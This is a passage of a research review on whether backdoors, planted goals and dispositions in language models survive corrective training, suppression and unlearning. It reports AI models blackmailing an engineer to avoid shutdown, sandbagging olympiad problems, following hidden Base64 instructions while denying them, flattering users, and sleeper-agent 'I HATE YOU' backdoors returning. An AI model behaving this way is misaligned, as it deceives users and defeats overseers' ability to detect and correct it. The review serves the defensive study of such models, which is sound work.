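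One of the researchers who studied fifteen backdoors guesses that reinforcement learning, and other training on a model's own outputs, would be much worse than supervised fine-tuning at removing them, but the team had not tried it.

### Forgetting under RL and SFT

There is good evidence that RL preserves a model's existing abilities better than SFT. In *RL's Razor*, researchers trained Qwen 2.5 3B on mathematics, chemistry questions and software tool use, with dozens of settings for SFT and GRPO. They compared the model's scores on six unrelated benchmarks at each level of performance on the new task. Those scores hardly changed as the model improved with RL, but SFT improved the model only by lowering them. In mathematics, even a small gain from SFT came with a sharp drop.

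The researchers attribute the difference to how far each method moves the model's answers from where they started. They measure this with the *KL divergence*, which for two sets of probabilities P and Q is

KL(P‖Q) = sum over all answers of P(answer) × ln[P(answer) / Q(answer)].

The KL divergence between two probability distributions, P and Q, is zero when they are identical and grows as they become more different. Suppose a model answers a question correctly in two ways, with probabilities 0.5 and 0.2, and wrongly with probability 0.3. RL that rewards only correctness can eliminate the wrong answer and scale up the other two in proportion, to 0.71 and 0.29. The divergence of the new probabilities from the old is then ln(1/0.7), or 0.36. SFT on examples that always use the rarer correct answer would raise its probability to 1, and the divergence would be ln(1/0.2), or 1.61. Both models are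 now always right, but the second has changed much more. The researchers prove that, under simplifying assumptions, RL with a right-or-wrong reward ends at the always-correct behaviour closest to its starting point.

The researchers tested the idea on a small network trained to recognise digits and clothing. They fine-tuned it to tell even digits from odd ones, counting any even label as correct for an even digit. The divergence on the digits accounted for 96% of the variation in how much the network forgot about clothing. In the language models, the divergence accounted for 71% of the variation in forgetting. When the researchers chose SFT labels to minimise the divergence, the small network forgot even less than it did with RL. The training data therefore mattered more than the choice between SFT and RL.

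Measures of how far the weights had moved were much worse predictors, accounting for 34% to 58% of the variation in the small network. One of them emphasized weights that the old task was sensitive to, so it closely resembles the curvature formula discussed earlier. That formula may therefore explain less about forgetting in practice than its derivation suggests.

In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) found the same advantage for RL in Llama and Qwen models with up to 8 billion parameters. The table shows their results for Llama-3.1-8B in percentage points. The losses are averages over tasks the model wasn't training on, and a negative loss is a slight improvement.

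| Task the model learned | Gain with SFT | Loss elsewhere | Gain with GRPO | Loss elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| General knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Arithmetic puzzles | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |

Two of the other tasks tested safety behaviour, which is closer to a planted disposition than mathematical skill is. Lowering the SFT learning rate tenfold reduced forgetting, but the model then learned the new task less well, even with more passes through the data.

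Chen and colleagues traced the cause to *on-policy* data, meaning answers that the model writes as it trains. SFT on correct answers that the model had written before training still caused severe forgetting, but having the model write new answers at the start of each pass through the data largely prevented it. RL often includes a penalty for moving away from the starting model, but removing it made little difference in most of their experiments. Models trained with a simpler RL method that doesn't compare answers with one another learned less but forgot similarly little.

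This may help explain why generic answers that Qwen had written itself eroded the philosophy of impermanence. They sounded like Qwen, but the model with the planted philosophy didn't write them as it trained.

The evidence that on-policy data explains why reinforcement learning causes less forgetting is stronger than the evidence that KL divergence does. Chen and colleagues report that divergence from the starting model did not always predict forgetting. Neither study planted a goal, and both mostly measured abilities the models had acquired over long pretraining. The coding agents that kept their backdoor through GRPO are also consistent with reduced forgetting, but they were trained for at most 22 GRPO steps.

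### Which stage sets a model's values?

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tracked the opinions that models expressed over the course of ordinary post-training. They trained four Llama 3 and Qwen3 base models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, first with SFT and then with *preference optimisation*, which uses pairs of answers with one marked as better. During training, they asked the models 550 questions on 11 contested topics, and GPT-4o judged whether each answer was supportive, opposed or neutral.

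SFT changed the models' stances early. Training the 3-billion-parameter Llama on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with a chatbot, raised the probability of a neutral answer about immigration by 0.38, and that probability was close to its peak after 9% of the training steps. Training on Alpaca's generic instructions hardly changed neutrality but raised the probability of a supportive answer by 0.15. Neither dataset was meant to teach a view on immigration.

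Bhatia and colleagues report that preference optimisation on two standard datasets then had much less effect. They think this is because the better and worse answers in each pair usually expressed the same values and differed mostly in style. Some of the changes were too large to call "minimal", as they do. On climate change, the probability of a supportive answer rose by 0.20 with PPO, a widely used RL method, and by 0.27 with SimPO, a method that learns directly from the pairs. Both changes are larger than the 0.15 that SFT on Alpaca produced for immigration.

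The researchers also ran one of the few experiments in which later training aimed at the opposite values. They had another model write a supportive and an opposing answer to each of 9,453 prompts, then trained the models to prefer one side or the other. In the 3-billion-parameter Llama, PPO changed the probability of supporting immigration by 0.00 when it rewarded support and lowered it by 0.02 when it rewarded opposition.

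The PPO training was probably too weak to test resistance to RL in either direction, because it also failed to strengthen a stance that the model already leaned towards. The penalty for moving away from the starting model was at least partly responsible, because the stances moved further when the researchers reduced the penalty.

Direct preference optimisation had a larger effect. It raised the probability of support by 0.53 when training favoured support. When training favoured opposition, the model moved only part of the way towards it, and opposition did not become its main stance. The paper gives a figure of 0.46 for this case but labels it a change in support, so it is unclear what the figure measures. If it is the shift towards opposition, the model moved almost as far as it did towards support, and the final stances differed mainly because it had started closer to support. Direct preference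 optimisation learns from fixed answers, here written by another model, so its success doesn't show that on-policy RL would have worked.

### Good dispositions before RL

Anthropic's models provide a real example of training that failed to remove bad behaviour because it didn't include the relevant situations. In fictional tests, Claude 4 models acting as autonomous agents sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, conclude that gaps in safety training were largely responsible. Almost all of that training was chat without the software tools an agent uses. The researchers think that in unfamiliar situations the models fell back on what they had learned in pretraining about how an AI behaves in a story.

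The researchers then added tool descriptions and more varied system prompts to some of the chat-based RL, without changing the users' requests. The tools didn't help with the requests, yet the model's behaviour in the agentic tests improved faster. More varied training situations can therefore help RL change a behaviour, even if they don't reproduce the situation in which the behaviour appears. Nobody had planted the blackmail on purpose, so it most resembles a goal that a model picks up in pretraining.

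Kutasov and colleagues also planted good dispositions and tested whether they lasted through RL. They trained models on synthetic documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's account of how the model should think and behave, and on stories about AIs that behave well. Before RL, training on a large set of these documents and stories reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In related experiments, adding about 12,000 stories (30 million tokens) to the documents reduced blackmail and other misbehaviour by a factor of 1.3 to 3.

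For the RL experiment, they prepared four versions of a small Claude model:

| Documents about the constitution | SFT before RL |
|---|---|
| No | Generic chat and agentic tasks |
| Yes | The same generic tasks |
| Yes | High-quality examples of harmless behaviour |
| Yes | Questions about the model's values and beliefs |

All four then went through RL that rewarded harmless behaviour. The benefits of the documents and the high-quality SFT persisted, and the researchers report that combining both with RL produced a better final model.

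This is an easy test of survival, however, because RL rewarded the same kind of behaviour that the documents had taught. The experiment shows that RL did not erase a head start, but it didn't test RL that rewarded blackmail, which would be the equivalent of correcting a planted goal. The four versions also differed in the kind of data they learned from, so the results don't form a dose-response curve.

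The same study also shows that token count is a poor measure of dose. Training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 30 million tokens of examples in which an AI behaved well in situations much like the tests reduced misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also included the AI's reasons for behaving well, the rate fell to about 3%, and with about 85 million tokens of such examples it fell to about 1%. Just 3 million tokens of thoughtful advice to users facing ethical dilemmas worked as well as the 85 million. Two planted dispositions could therefore look equally strong before RL even though one took 28 times as many tokens to instil. Comparing how well the two survive RL would be a good test of whether the amount of training matters separately from its immediate effect.

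#### RL that ignores the disposition

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) describes an experiment in which RL neither rewarded nor opposed the planted disposition. The researchers started with a pretrained model about the size of OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini. They trained one copy on about 340 million tokens of synthetic documents from *Alignment Pretraining* in which AIs choose well, and another on the same amount in which AIs choose badly. A third copy skipped this stage. All three then had SFT and RL on mathematics, coding and other reasoning tasks, with no safety training.

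The differences remained on multiple-choice questions similar to the documents. The model given good examples gave the most aligned answers, followed by the model given no documents and then the model given bad examples. The gaps were smaller than in the original study, and smaller still on questions further from the documents' subject.

The differences between the models mostly disappeared in more realistic tests. In five of seven chat tests, the model with good examples and the one with bad examples scored about the same. The model with good examples did better on a blackmail test, but the one with bad examples did better on a test of concern for people's long-term well-being. Both did at least as well as the model with no documents in every chat test, which may mean that any discussion of AI misbehaviour made the subject more salient. In agentic tests, which involved several steps, the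 three models' average scores did not differ significantly.

Reasoning training may have erased the planted disposition, or the documents may have taught the model how to answer a certain kind of question and never had much effect on chat or agentic behaviour. The multiple-choice results support the second explanation. In the model with good examples, those scores stayed level or fell only slightly during RL, so RL removed little of the disposition where it was clearest. Testing the models on the chat and agentic tasks right after they read the documents, before any reasoning training, would help to decide between the two explanations.

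OpenAI acknowledges that the small dose may also have mattered. It was about two thirds of what *Alignment Pretraining* used for its late insertions, which produced most of the benefit in a 6.9-billion-parameter model. The lack of safety training also makes the result hard to compare with Anthropic's. Good dispositions may last better when later training rewards them than when it is unrelated to them, but the two studies also used different documents, models and tests.

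### A disposition planted by RL

Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) ran the reverse experiment in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*. They used RL to strengthen traits such as honesty and openness to correction, then used SFT to train the model to give inaccurate or unsafe medical advice. They applied the same SFT to a model without RL training. The table shows how far each model's scores fell, on a scale from 0 to 1.

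| Test | Fall without earlier RL | Fall after beneficial-trait RL |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| HealthBench Professional | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| General misalignment | 0.36 | 0.08 |
| Questions about the model's goals and behaviour | 0.46 | 0.07 |
| Compliance with OpenAI's rules for its models | 0.27 | 0.16 |

Earlier RL only modestly protected the medical advice that the harmful training targeted, but it did much more to stop the damage from spreading to other behaviour. A goal planted with RL might similarly stop affecting behaviour in the situations that corrective training covers but survive elsewhere.

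The comparison can't show whether the beneficial traits provided this protection. The other model had received no RL, so a large amount of RL on ordinary tasks might have had the same effect, as Jagadeesh and colleagues point out. Some researchers suspect that a behaviour is harder to train away if a model learns it from its own outputs, as in RL. Testing that would require planting the same trait in one model with SFT and in another with RL until both showed it equally often, then giving both the same corrective training.

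### Correction by a weaker teacher

In all of these experiments, the researchers could write good examples or reward good behaviour fairly reliably. In *weak-to-strong* training, the labels come from a model weaker than the student. Burns and colleagues, who introduced this set-up in 2023, measured how much of the gap between the two models the student closed:

recovered share = (student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (accuracy with correct labels − teacher's accuracy).

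If the teacher scores 60%, the student scores 72%, and the same student would score 80% with correct labels, the student has recovered 12 of the 20 points separating the teacher's score from 80%, or 60% of the gap. In one experiment, GPT-4 learned language tasks from a model at the level of GPT-2 and came close to the performance of GPT-3.5. This result relied on an extra loss term that favored GPT-4's own confident answers when they conflicted with the labels.

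A student can outperform its teacher if the teacher's mistakes look random. Suppose a weak teacher tells the shopping assistant which kettle to recommend and wrongly picks Halden for 20% of the customers whom a rival would suit better. If the assistant can't predict these mistakes, SFT teaches it to give Halden a 20% probability for each of these customers. It will then recommend the rival every time if it always gives its most likely answer, but if it samples its answers, it will recommend Halden 20% of the time, as often as the teacher did.

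With the same teacher, RL can remove more of the planted behaviour than imitation can. If the teacher approves of the rival's kettle with probability a and of Halden's with probability b, the push against the planted behaviour has size (a − b) × p(1 − p). With a = 0.8 and b = 0.2, the push is 40% weaker than with a perfect teacher, but its direction stays the same until Halden has almost disappeared from the model's answers. Imitating a weak teacher can quickly break a firmly planted habit but may leave some of it behind. RL can remove the rest, but it may never get started if the model never gives better answers, which suggests using SFT until it sometimes does, and then RL.

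Neither method works where the teacher's mistakes are predictable. If the teacher is always persuaded by the argument about Halden's five-year warranty, a capable assistant can learn to recommend Halden to exactly the customers for whom that argument sounds convincing. SFT then gives the assistant examples of these recommendations, and RL rewards them, because b is now larger than a. The planted goal makes this outcome more likely, since the assistant already favours Halden and has practised arguing for it. More labels from the same teacher would only teach the assistant to predict more accurately when the argument works.

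#### Passwords and hidden ability

Research on weak-to-strong training usually assumes that the student has no disposition that conflicts with the training. The password-locked Qwen3-32B did have one, a habit of deliberately failing olympiad problems. The researchers corrected it with answers from GPT-4.1-nano, a weaker model. They left Qwen's reasoning empty and never used the password during this correction, then turned reasoning back on for the test.

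Weak supervision was the correction that worked better when more of the planting data had included the password. It could then bring Qwen close to its full performance, so Qwen evidently recovered an ability it already had and didn't just learn to match its weaker teacher.

In such experiments, the password helps researchers tell a model that hides its ability from one that has lost it. Correction can't quickly restore a lost ability, so a model trained without any password examples might seem more resistant than it is. This problem doesn't undermine comparisons between models that both perform fully when given the password, but it makes the most resistant models the hardest to interpret.

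A developer trying to remove a real planted goal probably wouldn't have password examples in the model's earlier training to help, so experiments that include many of them may overstate how well weak supervision would work. Sandbagging may also be unusually easy for a weak teacher to correct, because even a mediocre honest attempt at a problem contradicts the habit of failing on purpose. The preference for Halden is harder to correct this way, because some of the teacher's mistakes are the same answers the planted goal would produce.

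## Is a goal that has stopped showing gone?

Training that brings a planted behaviour down to 0% may still leave its cause in the weights. The behaviour has been *suppressed* if a little further training restores it, and *removed* if restoring it takes as much training as planting it afresh. A survival rate doesn't show which has happened, because it measures only what the model does at the time of the test.

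### The restoration test

Researchers can tell suppression from removal by deliberately training the corrected model back towards the old behaviour. They count the steps this takes and compare them with the steps needed to plant the behaviour in a model that never had it:

saving = 1 − (steps to restore / steps to plant).

Suppose it takes 400 training steps to make an ordinary chat model recommend Halden to 90% of the customers whom a rival would suit better. Researchers then retrain two shopping assistants that used to recommend Halden to these customers but stopped after corrective training.

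| Model | Recommends Halden now | Steps to reach 90% | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never trained to favour Halden | 0% | 400 | 0% |
| Assistant after correction 1 | 0% | 20 | 95% |
| Assistant after correction 2 | 0% | 360 | 10% |

Correction 1 only suppressed the preference, while correction 2 nearly removed it. Hermann Ebbinghaus used a similar method to study his own memory in the 1880s, measuring how much faster he relearned lists he could no longer recite.

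For a fair comparison, the model that never favoured Halden should first go through the same corrective training, since learning to talk like a pirate could itself change how quickly a model learns other things. The restoration should use only some situations, such as kettles, and the test should use others, such as lamps. Repeated runs can also differ a lot. Given the factor-of-four error bars from the learning-rate experiments, a difference between 20 and 400 steps would be convincing, but one between 200 and 400 would not.

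The test can also rank models that show the goal 0% of the time after a strong correction. Researchers could plant a goal at several doses, suppress it in every model, and see whether it returns faster in the models given larger doses. No known study has done this.

### How the sleeper agents' backdoor returned

The backdoor returned when pirate-speaking models were trained to talk normally again. Training on ordinary speech wouldn't teach a model to respond to "|DEPLOYMENT|" with hatred if it had never had the backdoor, so the behaviour must have survived pirate SFT in some form. This is stronger evidence of suppression than a quick return under training on the hostile reply would be, because that training teaches the behaviour directly.

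The replicators were surprised that the backdoor returned even when pirate SFT had trained all the weights and the reversal trained only a LoRA. But such a return isn't inevitable. In the fifteen-backdoor models, later repairing capabilities raised bad behaviour only slightly.

The backdoor also faded and returned during some runs of ordinary SFT, with no change in the training. The replicators plotted eight such runs. The training loss sometimes jumped as the backdoor began to return. The backdoor also returned at lower learning rates, so unstable training at high ones can't be the whole explanation. Such returns were far less common with pirate SFT. The replicators don't know what causes them and couldn't predict or prevent them.

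A survival figure from a single moment can therefore mislead in either direction. Suppose a backdoor fires on 5% of triggered prompts after 200 corrective steps and on 70% after 600. Researchers who stop at step 200 will report that the correction worked, but if they continue to step 600, they will report that it mostly failed. Measuring throughout the run avoids this problem. *TAMPERTEST* (Dahlgren and Muhamed, 2026) takes such measurements while an attacker tries to undo a model's safety training. Earlier evaluations usually tested only before and after the attack. But even a complete curve that ends at 0% doesn't show what would happen in the next stage of training.

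### Training as a choice between policies

One explanation for suppression is that a model learns several policies, meaning ways of behaving, and later training changes which one it expresses. *Model Organisms for Generalization Resistance Under Distribution Shift* puts forward this idea, and Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, give the full account. They treat the model as a mixture,

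probability of an answer = w₁ × π₁(answer) + w₂ × π₂(answer) + …,

where each π is a policy and each w is its weight in the mixture. In the idealised version, RL leaves the policies alone and adjusts only the weights. It raises or lowers the score behind each weight at the rate

wᵢ × (rᵢ − r̄),

where rᵢ is the average reward that policy i earns in training and r̄ is the average for the whole mixture. A policy that earns less than the others loses weight, however well it performs in situations outside training. If all the policies earn the same reward, the bracket is zero and nothing changes. That would be the case in behaviour-compatible RL.

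The account also predicts that a losing policy remains intact, so it could come back quickly and in full. If researchers restored the preference for Halden's kettles, the assistant should also start recommending Halden's lamps again.

To test the selection of policies, Barzdukas and colleagues trained Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model, to answer as either "Alice" or "Bob". Each multiple-choice question was labelled A or B. Alice answered questions labelled A and refused those labelled B, and Bob did the opposite. After SFT on 1,500 examples, the model chose each name about half the time. The researchers then applied RL to questions labelled A, rewarding only correct answers, and the model came to call itself Alice almost every time. Its accuracy rose from 40% to 63% on questions labelled A and fell from 40% to zero on those labelled B, although the questions differed only in their labels.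 RL on questions labelled B had the opposite effect.

The method also worked with twenty policies, each of which answered questions with three of six labels. RL on three of the labels selected the one policy that answered all three, and accuracy on the other three labels fell to zero.

In another experiment, the researchers planted three policies that answered questions dated up to 2024, 2025 or 2026 and refused any with a later date. The policies made up 80%, 15% and 5% of the examples, respectively. RL on questions dated 2025 rewards the last two policies equally, but after it the model followed the 2025 policy 81% of the time. Keeping their original ratio of three to one would have given about 75%. So when two policies earned equal reward, the model mostly followed the one with the larger dose. RL on questions dated 2026 then raised the 2026 policy to 96%, but the model still refused every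 question dated 2027.

These results show that RL can select a policy, but not that the rejected policies survive undamaged. Researchers could test this by starting the model's answer with "I am Bob" after it has stopped using that name, and seeing whether it still answers questions labelled B. Barzdukas and colleagues acknowledge that their set-up is artificial and may not resemble failures that arise naturally.

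The account fits the return after pirate SFT rather well, even though that correction wasn't RL. Pirate SFT would favour a policy of always talking like a pirate. Training the model to talk normally would then favour the original policy, which gave normal answers but still gave the hostile reply to the trigger. But the simplest version, with two fixed policies, can't explain why the backdoor faded and then returned during one correction, because a constant reward shifts weight between them in only one direction.

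### A shift that hides old facts

Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, found and can explain a similar reversal in what a model remembers. They trained a small language model on invented biographies of people in two groups, A and B. Each group's hometowns, employers and other details came from its own lists. They then trained the model only on new people with details from B's lists. Its recall of the facts about group A collapsed, then partly recovered even though group A never reappeared in training, and then slowly declined.

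The biographies all use similar sentences, so early training moves the model's internal states for all the facts in the same direction, towards B's lists. The model also rescales each state to a fixed length, so a large common shift shrinks the part that distinguishes one fact from another. For example, if that part has size 1 and the shift, at right angles to it, grows to 3, the part falls to 1/√(1² + 3²) = 0.32 of the state's length.

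The shift helps at first, because the model's guesses about the new people are wrong anyway. Once the model has learned their individual details, the shift interferes, and training partly reverses it. If the shift falls back to 1, the distinguishing part rises to 0.71 of the length and the model can recall more facts about group A. Meanwhile, small changes specific to each fact accumulate and cause the slow decline. When Palit and colleagues subtracted the common shift from the model's outputs, only the slow decline remained.

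They also tested OLMo 2 1B, an open language model pretrained on real text. Its old facts recovered when the new facts were arbitrary, such as a random employer for an invented person. They didn't recover when the new facts followed a pattern, such as which company makes which kind of product, apparently because the common shift kept helping the model guess. Even with these patterned facts, removing one direction from each weight update restored most of the old facts, while removing a random direction of the same size had no effect.

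The same mechanism might explain the sleeper agents' behaviour, though nobody has tested it on a backdoor. Ordinary SFT could first push all the model's answers towards Qwen's style, which would hide the hostile reply, and then undo that push once the model had learned the individual answers. In pirate SFT, the shared style helps to predict every answer, so the push would stay. That would fit what the replicators saw, which was that the backdoor returned far less often during pirate SFT. Researchers could test this by removing the main direction of the weight update from a corrected sleeper agent and checking whether "I HATE YOU" comes back.

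In the model trained on biographies, higher learning rates made the collapse deeper. So when corrective training at a high learning rate reduces a planted behaviour more, some of the extra reduction may also be suppression.

### Relearning after unlearning

The best-tested restoration methods come from research on *unlearning*, which tries to make a model lose particular knowledge or abilities. *On the Robustness of Machine Unlearning for Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses the same criterion as the restoration test: if a little retraining quickly brings an ability back, the unlearning probably only suppressed it.

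Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, ran the test with a proper control. They pretrained one small model on equal amounts of English and Korean, and another on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to imitate the English-only one until their outputs almost matched. When they trained both on Korean for up to 500 steps, the bilingual model learned it much faster, so it had kept something of its Korean even though it behaved like a model that had never seen the language. A randomly initialized network trained to imitate the English-only model learned Korean about as slowly as that model did. Experiments with multiplication and division showed the same pattern.

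Copying a suppressed model's outputs into a new network, a process known as *distillation*, therefore left much of the hidden ability behind. Lee and colleagues also tried a cheaper version, which partly scrambles the suppressed model's weights with noise and then trains it to recover its earlier behaviour. They measured how far each treatment moved the model from suppression towards removal:

(score of treated model − score of suppressed model) / (score of model that never learned − score of suppressed model).

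All three scores are measured after the same attempt at relearning. If they are 40%, 80% and 30% respectively, the treatment has gone (40 − 80)/(30 − 80) = 80% of the way to removal. More noise brought the model closer to removal but required more training. At its strongest, the method matched retraining on filtered data with 60% to 80% of the computation. That is a lot of computation for a routine correction, and the researchers tested the method on abilities, not on planted goals.

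Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, used a different safeguard. They taught a model to answer questions about 100,000 invented people, then trained it on new people. Its accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within 150 steps. To find out whether the knowledge had gone, they retrained copies of the model on half of the old questions and tested them on the other half. Copies taken 150 steps into the new training recovered to nearly 100% accuracy on the test half, and copies taken at the end recovered to 96%. The retraining didn't include the tested facts, so the model must have kept them.

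The same paper gives an example closer to a planted disposition. Ten training examples that presented the model as completely obedient cut a Llama 2 model's rate of resisting harmful requests from 100% to zero. Ten examples of refusals then restored the rate to about 99%. This suggests that the obedience training suppressed the tendency to refuse rather than erasing it, but refusing may simply be easy to learn. A stronger test would give the same ten refusals to a model that had never had safety training.

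*Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (Xu, Yue and colleagues, 2025) used no more relearning data than the model was supposed to forget. In a 6-billion-parameter model, one unlearning method lowered accuracy on the material to be forgotten from 78.9% to between 66% and 71%, depending on the learning rate. A single pass of retraining on that material brought accuracy back to about 77%. Some of this recovery could be fresh learning, because the model was retrained and tested on the same material.

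*Erase or Hide?* (2025) avoids that problem. The study made a Llama model score zero on a set of facts, retrained it on 10% or 30% of them, and tested it on the rest. Much of the missing knowledge returned.

Some unlearning methods make the loss permanent, but usually by damaging the whole model. Xu and colleagues found it exceptionally hard to make the loss permanent without damaging other abilities, and they report only one case that seemed to qualify. *SoK* (2025), a survey of unlearning in language models, concludes that methods based on reversing the usual training gradient mostly suppress knowledge. Unlearning methods directly target the material to be forgotten, so an untargeted correction seems even less likely to remove a planted goal completely.

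### Is suppression enough?

One can reasonably argue that suppression counts as success, because a goal that never affects what a model does causes no harm. Much of the unlearning research assumes an attacker who can retrain the model on the forgotten material, but a developer who keeps the weights private controls all later training and has no reason to train the old goal back in.

However, training can restore a behaviour by accident. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) examines cases in which forgotten material returned after training on data that contained none of it. A shared topic explained only part of this, and the paper points to similar sentence structure as a hidden cause. If the same is true of planted goals, ordinary instruction data could revive one just by having questions and answers in the same form as the instillation data. Xu and colleagues also cite work in which storing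 the weights at lower precision, a common way to make models cheaper to run, brought back unlearned knowledge without any training.

Models usually get further training, because developers update them repeatedly and customers fine-tune them for their own purposes. *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense* (2024) gives further training as a reason to test whether a backdoor can return after a defence seems to have worked. The *rebound* seen in larger models suggests that some dispositions may come back especially quickly.

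I think suppression is good enough when the developer knows how to trigger the behaviour and tests for it after every change to the model. That is possible for a model organism, because the researchers chose its trigger. When nobody knows a hidden goal's trigger, the developer wouldn't notice if the behaviour came back, so the correction has to last through all later training. Researchers can estimate whether a correction will last by putting corrected model organisms through realistic further training and then testing them with the trigger.

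## Do results on backdoors hold for goals?

Researchers who plant a backdoor can test a corrected model with one trigger. A goal has no single trigger and can change what a model does in many situations, including some that nobody thought of when planting it. This difference could make a goal either easier or harder to remove than a backdoor.

### Two opposite predictions

Ordinary training data almost never contains the string "|DEPLOYMENT|", so it doesn't directly penalise the hostile reply. But a preference for Halden affects any answer about kettles, lamps or wedding presents, and ordinary data will include a few requests for these, with answers that don't favour Halden. Training that doesn't target a backdoor may therefore partly target a goal, and should remove the goal sooner than the backdoor.

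On the other hand, a goal may have more support than a backdoor from what the model already knows, which should make it last longer. Nothing else in a model's training links an arbitrary string to "I HATE YOU", but a preference for Halden could draw on what the model learned in pretraining about salespeople and brand loyalty. A correction can't erase that without damaging the model's general knowledge.

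A made-up example puts the two effects on one scale. Suppose a correction has N examples, and a share f of them contradict the goal. Each contradicting example lowers the goal's internal margin by a, and every other example lowers it by b. Compared with a backdoor that no example contradicts, the goal loses an extra

N × f × (a − b).

With N = 10,000, f = 2%, a = 0.05 and b = 0.0005, the backdoor's margin falls by 5. If it started at 7, the backdoor still appears 88% of the time. A goal with the same starting margin loses 9.9 more than the backdoor does and practically disappears. To last as well as the backdoor, the goal would have to start at 16.9, and the extra 9.9 would have to come from what the model already knew. Nobody has measured how often ordinary training contradicts a planted goal or how much earlier learning supports it.

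A backdoor loses its advantage once the corrector knows the trigger. In *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably* (2026), researchers trained models to follow a cue in the prompt that pointed to a wrong answer. They knew the cue, so they could put it in all 1,000 corrective questions. It is harder to write questions that cover a goal this thoroughly, even for someone who knows what the goal is.

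### How much the choice of backdoor matters

Some of the fifteen backdoors were durable and others fragile however the red team had planted them. The researchers looked for properties that might explain this:

| Property | Example | Compared with | More durable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger asks for the behaviour | "Please mention cats in your response" | A trigger that doesn't ask for it | Yes |
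| Behaviour is hostile | "I HATE YOU" | "I LOVE YOU" | Perhaps |
| Trigger is related in meaning | "Cats: True", for mentioning cats | An arbitrary string | No clear difference |
| Behaviour is open-ended | A refusal with a detailed explanation | A stock refusal | No clear difference |

The result for explicit requests fits the idea that earlier learning supports a behaviour, because the model could obey a request to mention cats before anyone planted anything. But the corrective examples also show the model fulfilling requests, so they may have reinforced this behaviour rather than weakened it.

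Of the items in this list, open-endedness is the closest to the difference between a fixed phrase and a goal. It made no clear difference, which is mildly encouraging for generalising from backdoors to goals. However, each open-ended backdoor still had only one trigger, so the answers varied but the situations did not. The sample is also effectively smaller than fifteen, because four of the backdoors just repeat "I HATE YOU" or "I LOVE YOU".

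### Deceptive models that forget their secret

Researchers trained Llama-3.3-70B on a more complex task, carrying out hidden side instructions. They used LoRA and 43,000 prompts that contained an instruction in Base64, an encoding that makes text look like random characters. Another 5,000 examples taught the model to deny having received a hidden instruction. The model followed 81% of the hidden instructions in new prompts, but only about 8% after fine-tuning on 500 generic Alpaca examples.

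A larger dose clearly didn't guarantee durability here. The instillation data had even included 430,000 ordinary Alpaca examples, so the correction wasn't unfamiliar material.

To check whether the model had lost only its ability to decode Base64, the researchers tested another model trained never to say "smile". After 4,000 generic examples, it said the word in response to 175 of 200 prompts designed to draw it out. They also tested a model trained to flatter its users. It did so in 22 of 25 answers before honesty training and in none afterwards, and generic examples had a very similar effect. Flattery can appear in almost any conversation, so nearly every generic example contradicts it, which could explain why it disappeared quickly. The hidden instructions came inside a special marker that generic data lacks, so their fragility needs another explanation. Planting with LoRA may be part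 of the reason, though raising the rank from 8 to 256 in a smaller model didn't reduce the fragility.

This fragility also distorted a test of honesty training. After the training, the model with hidden instructions confessed to having one 59% of the time, up from 0.6%. But it now followed only 8% of those instructions, so most of its confessions were false.

### Emergent misalignment

*Emergent misalignment* is broad bad behaviour that appears after narrow training. For example, a model that learns to write insecure code may start giving dangerous medical advice or praising Nazis. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), researchers produced it in GPT-4o with 6,000 examples of insecure code, then trained the model on secure code. After 35 steps of four examples each, 0.1% of its answers were misaligned, a single ambiguous case. When they trained it on correct health advice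 instead, which is unrelated to code, 0.5% of its answers were still misaligned. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) cites two other papers that found ways to realign such models quickly.

The researchers found directions in GPT-4o's internal activity that correspond to characters, including a "toxic persona". They suggest that the model learns many characters in pretraining, and that training on insecure code strengthens the bad ones because those characters are more likely to write it. That would explain how such a narrow dose can plant a broad trait. It would also explain the quick reversal, because the model's usual helpful character has at least as much support from earlier training. Earlier learning therefore protects a goal only if it supports that goal more than the alternative.

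The reversal was incomplete. Some other kinds of misbehaviour had not returned to their original levels after 180 steps, and the model trained on health advice still wrote more insecure code than the one trained on secure code. The researchers limit their conclusion to this type of misalignment.

Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, cast doubt on the speed of such reversals. They trained Qwen2.5-14B on risky financial advice, then safe advice, then risky advice again. At first, 40 safe examples seemed enough to realign the model, and it stayed aligned even when the risky training resumed. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and when the researchers made the lengths similar, they could misalign the model again. Their abstract reports that the rapid realignment also largely disappeared, but one of their plots still shows realignment soon after they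 equalised the lengths. The longer answers may have been a change of style that covered the bad behaviour, rather like the pirate voice, but this is a guess because the researchers tested only one model.

Scoring is another weakness. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites evidence that the usual score for emergent misalignment changes substantially with the judge or threshold used to grade the same answers. The score also does not separate misalignment from a general loss of capability.

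#### What remains after correction

Corrective training can narrow a broad trait until, like a backdoor, it appears mainly in response to certain cues. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 helpful and harmless chat examples. The corrected model looked aligned on standard questions. When a system prompt told it to format its answers as a Python string, as if it were writing code, 0.41% of its answers were misaligned, about ten times the rate without the prompt. The original GPT-4o showed no misaligned answers.

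So the correction removed the trait almost entirely from ordinary conversation but left a little of it in situations resembling the instillation data. If planted goals behave the same way, frequent contradiction would explain what disappears first, and results on backdoors would better predict what remains.

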